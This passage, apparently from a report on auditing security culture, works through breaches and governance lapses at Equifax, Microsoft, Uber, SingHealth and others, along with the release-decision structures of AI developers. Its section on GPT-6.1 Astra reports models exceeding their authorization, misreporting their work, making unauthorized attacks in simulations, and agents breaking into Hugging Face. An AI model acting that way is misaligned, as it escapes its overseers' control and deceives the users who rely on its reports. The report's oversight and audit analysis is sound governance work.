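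In April 2025 Microsoft said that the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers over 11 months. It also said that it had moved the signing keys for its consumer and organizational login systems into specialized hardware that replaces them automatically. This fixes the most serious lapse in the 2023 case. In November 2025 it reported that engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) reports that Microsoft's leaders say the effort to reinvigorate its security culture is producing results.

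### Cultural change or better reporting

In July 2025 hackers, including groups linked to the Chinese government, used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organizations that ran it on their own servers. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft released a fix on July 8, but attackers found a way around it, and the company began releasing emergency fixes on July 20. The hackers also stole cryptographic keys that could let them back in even after customers installed the fixes.

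An incomplete fix can be an ordinary engineering mistake, and a company with a huge range of software will make some. To learn about culture, an auditor would ask whether engineers had wanted more time to look for variations on the attack, and how Microsoft staffed a product that it would rather customers replaced with its cloud version.

Another story from the same month is more informative because it involved a standing arrangement. ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to tell whether the work was safe. Microsoft said it had followed the government's requirements, but within days it stopped using engineers in China for this work. The arrangement had continued through 20 months of the Secure Future Initiative. Either nobody in the initiative had asked about it, or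 someone had asked and decided to keep it.

Most of Microsoft's published results come from goals that the company chose and measured itself. Those results could improve through better reporting alone, while teams outside the program carried on as before. To test for this, an auditor could pick several products that have no published target and check how long their serious flaws stay open and whether anyone has suspended a safeguard without setting an end date. If those products have improved too, the change probably goes beyond reporting.

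The auditor should also ask for a list of features that Microsoft delayed for security reasons, with the expected cost of each delay. After two years of putting security first, Microsoft should have some expensive examples. A count of newly reported problems is less useful, because it may rise when employees start looking for problems.

### Pay and promotion at AI developers

American public companies must disclose what they pay the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executives. The rule covers Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as well as Meta and, since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic. But the five may not include the person who runs the AI lab, let alone the managers who decide when a training run starts. An auditor should ask for the pay plans of everyone who can approve a training run or a release.

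Shares are often a stronger incentive than bonuses at a fast-growing company. An employee with $10 million in shares gains $2 million if a successful launch raises the company's value by 20 percent. A $50,000 security bonus is unlikely to persuade that employee to support a delay. The auditor should check whether the company can withhold or recover shares after a serious security failure, and whether it has ever done so.

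Paying an executive a bonus for having few incidents can make security worse, because it gives the executive a reason not to look for them. It is safer to base the bonus on a measure such as the share of suspended safeguards that teams restored on time, provided that internal audit calculates it and the executive can't extend the deadlines.

The auditor can identify everyone who delayed a launch on security or safety grounds over the past few years and compare their later careers with those of similar colleagues. There will usually be too few cases to show whether delaying a launch hurt their careers. Suppose a company promoted 3 of 12 people who had delayed a launch (25 percent) and 45 of 120 similar colleagues (37.5 percent). This looks like punishment, but if each of the 12 had a 37.5 percent chance of promotion, three or fewer would still be promoted about 28 percent of the time. So the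 auditor also needs to read the individual performance reviews, where a phrase such as "not a team player" may refer to a particular objection the person raised.

Whole teams can lose influence too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. An auditor could probably resolve the disagreement by comparing the team's staff, budget and manager before and after July, and checking who signed its assessments.

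### Who can stop a release

Few people at a company can stop a release that the chief executive wants, although anyone can ask for a delay. To stop one, a person needs formal authority, access to the test results before the release, and some protection from being fired for using that authority.

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster." The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group.

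Letting leadership override an advisory group leaves one identifiable person responsible for the outcome. A group with a veto might also block releases over trivial risks. An auditor needs a complete list of the group's recommendations and what leadership did with each one. If leadership has never overridden the group, the auditor should check whether the group ever recommended anything leadership didn't want.

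OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, sounds stricter because it rules out deploying a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides, so the chief executive apparently also decides what is acceptable. The newer framework does commit OpenAI to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable, and an auditor can ask for that justification and check whether it was written before the release.

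OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), its Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said then that the committee and the full board could delay a release. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorney general of Delaware described the committee as having the power to halt a release. That power goes well beyond the role the White House accord gives board committees, which is to receive reports.

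The other developers' published policies are less specific. The table uses the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so an auditor should start from the current versions.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who could stop it against the chief executive's wishes | Main doubt |
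|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" together | The officer, by withholding approval, or the board | The officer has been a co-founder of the company |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal group | The board and its safety committee | They depend on management for information |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies, such as its safety councils | Unclear within DeepMind, though Google's own leaders could | Executives might control the councils |
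| Meta | A leadership team | Probably nobody | Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes |
| xAI | Not specified, though it planned to name "risk owners" for particular dangers | Nobody named | The owners' powers are unclear |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest written answers. Anthropic also set up an independent trust to choose a majority of its directors, which should make the board harder for the chief executive to control. But authority to enforce a rule achieves little if the company weakens the rule, as Anthropic and others did with their pledges to pause.

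The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a model's dangerous test results to the decision whether to release it. A risk owner there might find that a model had crossed a threshold but have no rule to cite for stopping its release.

OpenAI's history also shows how formal authority can fail. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Any director who now considers halting a release against Altman's wishes will remember this, even though the dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with the chief executive, so an auditor should consider pay and authority together.

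Competition can lead a developer to weaken its safeguards without anyone overriding a rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. An auditor should ask whether anyone has proposed using this clause, since even a rejected proposal would be evidence about the company's priorities.

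### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on both. It had improved in other ways, including being less lazy.

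According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI scrapped the release just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions at all. OpenAI gave up the launch but kept much of the work, because it will keep using the same underlying model to build later versions.

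There are other explanations besides a strong safety culture. Customers don't want a product that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a purely commercial company might also have held the model back. Outside pressure may have contributed too. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve customers one at a time.

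The case also concerns safety more than security, despite the word "security" in Beaumont's headline. OpenAI's pauses that summer are more relevant to security culture. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls. It held back some larger training runs until August 28. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra compute. OpenAI gave up something valuable by accepting this, but only after an incident.

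A pause isn't a reliable way to rank companies either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted, days before OpenAI announced its pause, that its own safety measures were good enough to keep going. If that was true, Anthropic had no reason to stop. An auditor would have to examine both companies' safeguards before drawing any conclusion about their priorities.

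To use the GPT-6.1 decision as evidence, an auditor would still need to know:

- Who made it. Beaumont says that researchers had raised concerns, but the published accounts don't identify the decision-maker. If Altman accepted the safety staff's advice, the case doesn't test whether anyone could have stopped a release that Altman wanted.
- When OpenAI set the bar. A pass mark that the company wrote down before the tests is much better evidence than one it chose after seeing the results.
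- Whether it applied the same bar to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had called that model its most aligned to date. But Jackson cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, published the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, which found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The auditor should compare both models' scores on identical tests.
- Whether employees kept using GPT-6.1. Jain said OpenAI wants models to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar as extremely high "when we ship it to users." OpenAI says it now has an alignment test that can block a model before internal use. The auditor should ask whether GPT-6.1 passed it and what access the model had.
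- What happened to the people who objected, including those whose objections to earlier models had failed.

Outsiders may soon be able to answer some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. A review of security culture would also need records of who approved or opposed each release, and of their later pay and promotions.

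## Tracing known problems and the decisions to leave them

A company makes only a few big release decisions a year, but every week it decides, or fails to decide, which known weaknesses to fix. These decisions leave dated records, so an auditor can follow a problem from the day someone found it to the day someone fixed it. For example, the credit bureau Equifax's own auditors had described the weaknesses behind its 2017 breach about 18 months before the hackers got in.

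### What Equifax knew in 2015

In April 2015 Equifax adopted its first standalone written policy on patching (installing fixes for known software flaws). Staff had 48 hours to fix a critical flaw, 30 days for a high-risk one and 90 days for a medium-risk one, unless they agreed on a different deadline with the security team. Internal auditors then checked how well patching was working and reported in October. The 2019 bipartisan report *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened to their findings.

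The auditors counted more than 1,000 known flaws on systems that outsiders could reach and more than 7,500 on internal ones. About 75 percent of the external flaws and 93 percent of the internal ones were over 90 days old. That comes to roughly 7,700 of the 8,500, or 91 percent. (The subcommittee's list of findings describes all 8,500 as more than 90 days overdue, which goes further than the audit did.)

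The policy was only four months old when the auditors did their count, so Equifax had inherited much of this backlog from a time without written deadlines. Equifax's former security chief told the subcommittee that the kind of flaw matters more than the number. That's fair, but the auditors had left out low-risk flaws, and their explanation for the backlog was more worrying than its size. They called Equifax's process for confirming fixes an "honor system." IT staff told the security team when they had installed a fix, and the security team then ran a scan. If the scan found nothing, the team assumed that the fix had worked or that the flaw had never been there.

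Managers agreed to act on all five of the audit's main findings:

| What the auditors found | What managers agreed to do | Deadline | Situation by the time of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fixed flaws late | Use automated tools | December 31, 2016 | Not in place across the company |
| Equifax had no complete inventory of its computers and software | Build one | June 30, 2017 | Still incomplete |
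| Staff waited for warnings before installing fixes | Install fixes routinely | December 31, 2016 | Done in some business units |
| Nobody properly verified the fixes | Track them centrally | Not reported | A tracking system existed, but nothing alerted managers to late repairs |
| The policy ignored how important each machine was | Set stricter rules for high-risk systems | December 31, 2015 | The former head of IT knew of no change to the policy |

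Equifax's internal audit team never went back to check. The former security chief said there had been direct follow-up, but when the subcommittee asked for evidence, Equifax pointed to documents such as draft wording for a presentation on risk. In February 2017 an analyst in Canada proposed a project to improve patching. Equifax never adopted it, though it said staff were already working on some of the same problems.

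Auditors can miss a known problem if they look only for missed deadlines. Managers had given themselves 20 months to build the inventory, and the hackers got in on May 13, 2017, seven weeks before it was due. An auditor who visited that spring would have found that the inventory was not yet overdue.

### The flaw Equifax couldn't find

On March 8, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build websites. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, and instructions for exploiting it were already public. The next day, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees and told them to install the fix within 48 hours.

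Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where people contest errors in their credit reports. The developer who knew this was not on the mailing list, and the developer's senior manager, who was, didn't forward the message. The security team's scans missed the flaw because they didn't search the right part of the system, and under the honor system no one followed up after a clean scan. Equifax installed the fix in August, nearly five months after the warning.

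The security team also held a monthly meeting about new threats. The Struts flaw came up in March and April and then dropped off the agenda, because the team didn't carry unfixed flaws over from one month's slides to the next. Attendance was optional, and Equifax didn't track it consistently. The subcommittee interviewed five senior security managers, and none could recall attending the March meeting, though some relied on summaries from colleagues. The head of IT, whose department had to install the fixes, described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down."

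The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable" and blames unclear lines of authority. According to Crowell's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, the House investigators found an "accountability gap" in a structure where the security chief reported to the top lawyer instead of the head of IT. The gap appears in the Senate interviews, where the security chief had assumed that IT had fixed the flaw because the scans were clean, while the head of IT said that checking the fixes was the security team's job.

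The hackers went unnoticed for 78 days. Equifax's tools for inspecting traffic to the portal needed a valid digital certificate, but the certificate had expired. The Senate report says it expired eight months before Equifax replaced it, and the House committee says 19 months. When staff installed a new one on July 29, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately. The House investigators found over 300 expired certificates, so this one was probably not an isolated slip.

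From the portal, the hackers could reach other databases because Equifax had not isolated its databases from each other. The company told the subcommittee it had chosen this design to support efficient business operations. This is the clearest case of Equifax putting another goal before security, but the Senate report doesn't identify who made the choice, when they made it or whether anyone reviewed it. The breach exposed data on about 145 million people by the Senate's count. The House's figure of 148 million is close to the Senate's count plus the 2.4 million people Equifax identified in March 2018.

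### The new chief executive's objection

Mark Begor, who became chief executive of Equifax in April 2018, defended the company's old security program in *Examining Private Sector Data Breaches* (2019), the record of a March 2019 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He argued that a breach doesn't prove that a company lacked an appropriate program or failed to take security seriously. He also understood that the program had been well funded and well staffed.

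The general point is right, but the best evidence against Equifax would stand even if the hackers had never found the portal. The 2015 audit listed 8,500 flaws, three of the managers' deadlines had passed by the start of 2017 with the work unfinished or undocumented, and internal audit did not follow up.

Begor's claim that there was enough money may even hurt his case. If it is true, a lack of resources can't explain the missed deadlines, and it becomes more likely that managers had other priorities. The former head of the threat and vulnerability team blamed the slow automation of patching on a lack of technology and staff, but the former head of IT knew of no staff shortage.

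When Senator Rob Portman asked how so many flaws could have gone unfixed, Begor replied that a large company always has many fixes under way. That is true, since a federal database recorded 2,165 critical flaws in 2017, or about six a day. But a steady flow of new flaws would produce a backlog of mostly recent ones, and nine out of ten of Equifax's unfixed flaws were more than 90 days old.

Several Equifax employees told the subcommittee that people at other companies had said the same thing could have happened to them. The subcommittee tested this by looking at Equifax's two main competitors. TransUnion began patching Struts within days. Experian hired a security firm to search for the flaw, found it on a server and took the server offline. Both companies had kept inventories of their software. TransUnion's written policy was actually more lenient than Equifax's, because it allowed a week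 for emergency fixes, so an auditor who compared only the policies would have ranked the two companies the wrong way around. (The subcommittee found no sign that hackers had tried the Struts flaw on either competitor, so their defenses may not have faced the same test.)

The connection between the audit and the breach is narrower than it sounded at the hearing. The Struts flaw wasn't announced until 2017, so it wasn't among the 8,500, and clearing the old backlog would not have removed it. A complete inventory probably would have led staff to it, though. The record is also incomplete, because Equifax didn't start saving its internal chat messages until September 15, 2017, seven weeks after staff had used them to discuss discovering the breach.

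### When internal audit misses the problem

Equifax's internal auditors found the problems but didn't go back to check on them, while Capital One's auditors had trouble finding problems in the first place. Capital One moved much of its computing to a public cloud service around 2015, and in 2019 a hacker took personal information about 106 million people. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined the bank $80 million for moving without an effective way to assess the risks and for being slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020).

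The Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that, according to the regulator, internal audit had failed to identify "numerous weaknesses" in how the bank managed its cloud systems. Willkie (2020), a law firm's summary of the order, adds that internal audit failed to report deficiencies to the board's audit committee, and that the board didn't take effective action to hold management accountable. The technical faults included weak network controls and an inadequate system of alerts.

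The order required a committee of independent directors and new plans for board oversight and internal audit, as LexBlog explains. American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* reports that the regulator later released the bank from the order. Because the order was part of a settlement, no court tested its findings. They still suggest that anyone tracing known problems should not assume internal audit's list is complete. An auditor who had assumed this at Capital One would have traced a short list of findings and missed the gaps that weren't on it.

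### Following a finding from discovery to closure

The tracing procedure is simple, though the records may be scattered across several teams:

1. Collect findings from every source, including internal audit, hired hackers who test the company's defenses, outside researchers, past incidents and engineers' own repair tickets.
2. Choose a period that ended long enough ago for most repairs to be due, such as the first half of last year. Draw a random sample of the findings from that period, with extra cases from the most severe.
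3. For each finding, record when someone discovered it, who owned it, its original deadline, every missed or extended deadline, and the date it was closed.
4. Record any exception, including who approved it, when, and for what reason. Do the same for any change in severity, because under a policy like Equifax's, downgrading a flaw from critical to medium turns 48 hours into 90 days.
5. Retest some of the findings that the company has marked as fixed, using a different method from the one the company used.
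6. Ask the owners of late repairs what they were working on instead, and check their answers against work records from the time.

The second step guards against the common mistake of sampling only the findings that are open on the day of the audit. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a month, fixes nine of them in ten days each and takes 300 days to fix the tenth. On a typical day it has about 13 open flaws, ten of them slow. An auditor who sampled only open findings might conclude that the company is slow to fix three-quarters of its flaws, when it is slow to fix only a tenth. Sampling only closed findings makes the company look faster than it is, because it leaves out the flaws nobody has fixed yet.

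Three measures summarize the results:

- **Overdue share** is the number of open findings past their original deadline, divided by all open findings that have a deadline. Equifax's was at least 91 percent in August 2015, unless the security team had agreed to longer deadlines.
- **Repeat-finding rate** is the number of findings this year that match a problem someone had already marked as fixed, divided by all findings this year. An honor system should produce a high rate.
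- **Expired-acceptance share** is the number of risk acceptances that passed their end date without a recorded review, divided by all those whose end date has passed.

A company can improve each of these measures without fixing anything. If 50 of its 200 open findings are past their original deadlines, its overdue share is 25 percent. If managers extend 40 of those deadlines and the company counts from the new dates, it can report 5 percent. Buying a better scanner also lowers the share temporarily, because it adds new findings that are not yet overdue, so the auditor should also report the number and age of overdue findings. A repeat-finding rate of zero may only mean that nobody checked again. Equifax never repeated its patching audit, so none of that audit's findings could be counted as repeats.

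Risk acceptances with no end date never expire, so auditors need to count them separately. Microsoft's open-ended pause in replacing its signing keys, for example, would not have raised the share of its risk acceptances that had expired.

The auditor should calculate the ratios from the company's full database where possible, because small samples are imprecise. If the true overdue share is 25 percent, a random sample of 50 could easily give a figure anywhere from 13 to 37 percent. The sample is more useful for checking whether the database is accurate and for reading the reasons people gave.

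### Reasoned acceptance and drift

A company can't fix everything at once, and leaving a weakness in place is often sensible. An auditor needs to distinguish reasoned acceptance from drift, where a weakness remains because nobody makes a fresh decision about it. Both can appear in a database as an open finding with an approved exception.

Suppose an AI developer has an old server that can read the weights of an unreleased model. Replacing it would interrupt a training run, so the head of infrastructure accepts the risk for 90 days, limits access to 12 people and adds an alert for large transfers. That is a good, reasoned decision. After 90 days the replacement is late, and the same manager extends the acceptance. By the fourth extension, 60 people and several hundred AI agents can use the server, the alert no longer works, and the form still contains the original paragraph about 12 people.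 The same manager signed this extension too, but it is drift, because it relies on safeguards that are no longer in place.

The most useful sign is whether the stated reason for leaving a problem unfixed changed when the facts did. An auditor can compare each extension with the previous one, then check whether the protections it mentions still exist. A risk acceptance written before the deadline shows that someone weighed the delay, while one written the week after the auditor asked for it shows very little. The person who signed should also have had the authority to pay for the repair, because someone without that authority could not have chosen to fix the problem.

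Drift can go unnoticed even when every form is complete. If one vice president approved 200 risk acceptances in an afternoon, nobody considered them individually. Auditors can check how many proposed acceptances the company rejected or shortened. If there were none, the approval process is probably a formality.

### Known problems at an AI developer

Tracing is harder at a frontier AI developer because many of its weaknesses have no ready-made fix or official severity score. If a test shows that an AI agent can get around the limits on its access, the company has to decide how serious that is, who owns it and how long a repair should take. The auditor should therefore check who sets the severity, and whether that person is also responsible for the schedule of the next model. The auditor should also count extensions to repair deadlines by week. If they cluster just before launches and the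 start of large training runs, the company is putting its schedule ahead of security.

Findings from outside tests are good ones to trace because the company can't easily change their date or wording. For instance, OpenAI widened its internal monitoring in 2026 after outside researchers had tested it.

An auditor can trace the public promises in an AI developer's safety framework in the same way. Each promise has a date, an owner and an event that triggers it. Triggers can differ even for the same model. For models at one level of hacking ability, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) would require strong protection against theft of the weights before development, and identity checks on users before release. An auditor who looked only at the release date would be months late in checking the protection of the weights. The example framework also includes a review at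 least once a year and a changelog, which would make later edits easier to find.

When a company misses a commitment, it may appear to have given itself an exception. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking a commitment to report publicly on its safety testing, and Google said it was meeting its commitments. Because the public could already use the model, an auditor would look for a definition of "experimental" written before the release and check whether Google had applied it consistently.

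### Promises that changed before they applied

A company can also avoid missing a promise by changing it first, which is why the dates of changes matter.

When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that precautions do much less for society if only some developers take them. That may be true, but the condition makes the promise hard to audit, because the company can decide later whether its rivals have done enough.

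OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, and released the models o3 and o4-mini the next day. The revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers OpenAI tracks, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI's revision had also cut back a requirement to test specially retrained versions of models, and that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this.

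OpenAI reported that neither new model reached its "High" danger level in the areas it still tracked, so there is no sign that the change let it release a model it would otherwise have had to withhold. The testing requirement deserves more attention because a test takes time whatever the result. An auditor could find out whether OpenAI had already run those tests on o3 and, if not, how long they would have taken.

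The Anthropic case is closer to a security audit. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders," a group that includes employees with certain kinds of access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that it might be large, because the company hadn't said how many employees had such access.

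The timing alone proves little. If a company releases a major model every eight weeks, a change made on a random day has a one in seven chance of falling within the eight days before a release. The Anthropic change is stronger evidence because it narrowed the standard the company was about to apply. Anthropic may still have honestly found that the original wording required something nobody yet knew how to do. The security team's assessments from that spring would help settle this, especially if they showed whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by May 22 and how waiting would have affected the company.

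Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors pressed ahead. The company also said that the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, which makes it easier to assess than an edit missing from a changelog. But the original promise was supposed to withstand competitive pressure. An auditor should ask which models Anthropic was training that month, and whether anyone inside had concluded that one of them would trigger a pause.

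OpenAI tightened some of its rules in 2026, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The auditor should ask any of these companies for the dated drafts of each rule change and the release schedule at the time. The published versions show what changed, but only the drafts can show whether someone proposed the change before or after learning that the old rule would cause a delay.

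## Checking whether bad news travels

An auditor can trace a problem only if someone recorded it. Repair tickets and risk acceptances omit problems that employees noticed but didn't report, so the records of a company where people keep quiet will show fewer problems than those of one where they speak up. The auditor therefore also has to find out how far bad news travels, from the employee who first notices a problem to the managers who can act on it and the affected people outside the company.

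### Four weeks of warnings at SingHealth

In the summer of 2018 hackers stole personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. They also took records of the medicines that 160,000 of those patients had received, including the prime minister's. The government convened a Committee of Inquiry under a retired judge, which published its findings in January 2019, as MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) records. (MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry.)

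IT administrators at Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the agency that ran SingHealth's computers, noticed failed attempts to log in to the patient database from June 11. The hackers began copying records 16 days later, on June 27, and an administrator stopped them on July 4. IHiS's senior managers didn't learn of the attack until July 9, four weeks after the first signs.

The committee praised several administrators for noticing the activity but found that they couldn't fully understand what it meant, according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI's 400-page report basically says attack could've been mitigated* (2019). They also had no clear instructions on what to do about it. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018), an earlier article on the hearings, notes that IHiS had no written protocol for reporting cyberattacks.

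The manager in charge of responding to security incidents heard about the suspicious activity but delayed reporting it. According to the committee, the manager waited because senior management was likely to put more pressure on the team once it knew, and because a false alarm would look bad, in the manager's view. HCAMag's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry* quotes the manager's testimony: "If I report the matter, what do I get?" The manager answered that more people would ask for updates.

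This testimony is fairly credible because it made the manager look bad. It also helps distinguish a cultural problem from a lack of training. An administrator who doesn't recognize an attack needs training, but a manager who suspects one and expects to suffer for mentioning it is reacting to the organization's culture. The committee similarly concluded that the way staff treat incidents is "very much shaped by organisational culture" (quoted in PwC, 2019). But the committee also found that the manager had misunderstood what counted as a security incident, so the manager might have stayed quiet in a more forgiving workplace too.

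An auditor could have discovered the fear of false alarms before a breach. If staff report anything that has even a one in ten chance of being an attack, most of their reports will usually be false alarms. A log in which nearly every report was a real attack therefore suggests that people wait until they are sure before reporting. The auditor can pick a few false alarms and ask the people who raised them what happened next.

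IHiS had mishandled a warning before. In 2014 one of its employees wrote to a competitor of the company that made SingHealth's patient records software, offering information about a flaw in the software. IHiS understandably fired the employee but never properly investigated the flaw. The committee concluded that the 2018 hackers had probably exploited a coding flaw in the same software. An organization can object to how someone raised a concern and still investigate it, so an auditor should check how it handled both the person and the concern.

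### Asking the workforce

The best-known attempt to measure whether workers speak up followed an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety culture at its American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel. BP paid for it, but Carolyn Merritt, the safety board's chairman, judged its work independent and credible. She also thanked BP for cooperating (*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*).

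The panel combined interviews, refinery visits, a survey and company documents (Rodriguez et al., 2011, *Impact of BP Baker Report*). It interviewed more than 700 people, and several thousand workers at BP's five American refineries completed the survey. The questions were about process safety, which means preventing explosions and leaks of dangerous chemicals rather than slips and falls. BP's managers had confused the two and taken declining injury rates as a sign that the refineries were under control.

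Workers marked how far they agreed with each statement in the survey, such as one about whether they could report hazards without fear. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) compared the answers by refinery and by type of job. Managers generally gave more favorable answers than operators and maintenance workers. The refineries also differed a good deal, which a company-wide average would have hidden. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point, in Washington State, but concluded that BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

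A gap between managers' and workers' ratings is useful evidence because one would expect it if bad news were not reaching managers. It could also arise because managers are partly grading their own work, or because workers in a dispute over pay may give low marks to everything. These other possible causes are a good reason to hold interviews as well, since an interviewer can ask for examples.

The panel's survey had other limits. It measured what people believed after living through a disaster and more than a year of investigations. It also couldn't show whether managers acted on what they heard. About two months before the explosion, consultants told managers at Texas City that a survey there had found exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident, but the managers didn't act in time.

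The Future of Life Institute proposes a simple version of the survey for AI developers. It considers it good practice for at least 70 percent of staff to agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could pass easily while its security team was afraid. For example, if 90 percent of 700 respondents in other jobs agree but only 40 percent of 100 respondents in security do, the combined figure is about 84 percent.

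Nonresponse can also skew the results, because the most frightened employees may be the least willing to trust a survey. If 600 of 1,000 employees respond and 450 of them agree with a statement, the company can report 75 percent agreement, but the true share among all employees could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. The auditor should report the response rate for each group and follow up where it is low.

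It also helps if the auditor runs the survey, keeps the raw answers and gives the company no results for groups smaller than about ten. Otherwise a manager with five staff could guess who complained. In interviews, questions about particular events work better than questions about feelings. The auditor can ask an engineer about the last security problem they noticed, whom they told, and how they learned the outcome, and then ask that engineer's managers for the worst security news of the past three months. If the engineers describe several serious problems and the managers can't think of any, the news stopped somewhere between them.

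### The breach that Uber hid

News of a breach at Uber reached senior people quickly and then went no further. In November 2016, two hackers emailed the company to say they had its data, which turned out to include records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the email.

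Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, as The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. Uber treated the payment as a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan sent a summary that left out the data theft. Uber disclosed the breach that November, a year after learning of it, and fired Sullivan.

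In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation. An appeals court rejected his objections to the jury instructions and upheld the conviction (McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*).

One executive's conviction is weak evidence about a company's culture. It matters more that other people at Uber knew and no one told the FTC. Evidence at the trial showed that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, had known about the payment, and a company lawyer had worked on the agreements.

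An auditor might have noticed the payment, because Uber's bug bounties normally went no higher than $10,000. Auditors have good reason to read the correspondence behind a reward that is ten times the usual limit, or one that comes with a nondisclosure agreement for someone who supposedly took no data. AI developers run bug bounties too, so this check applies to them with little change.

### Comparing public statements with internal records

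A company can also mislead the public by overstating how good its everyday security is, even if it hides no incident. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. SolarWinds made the network software that Russian hackers had used to reach federal agencies.

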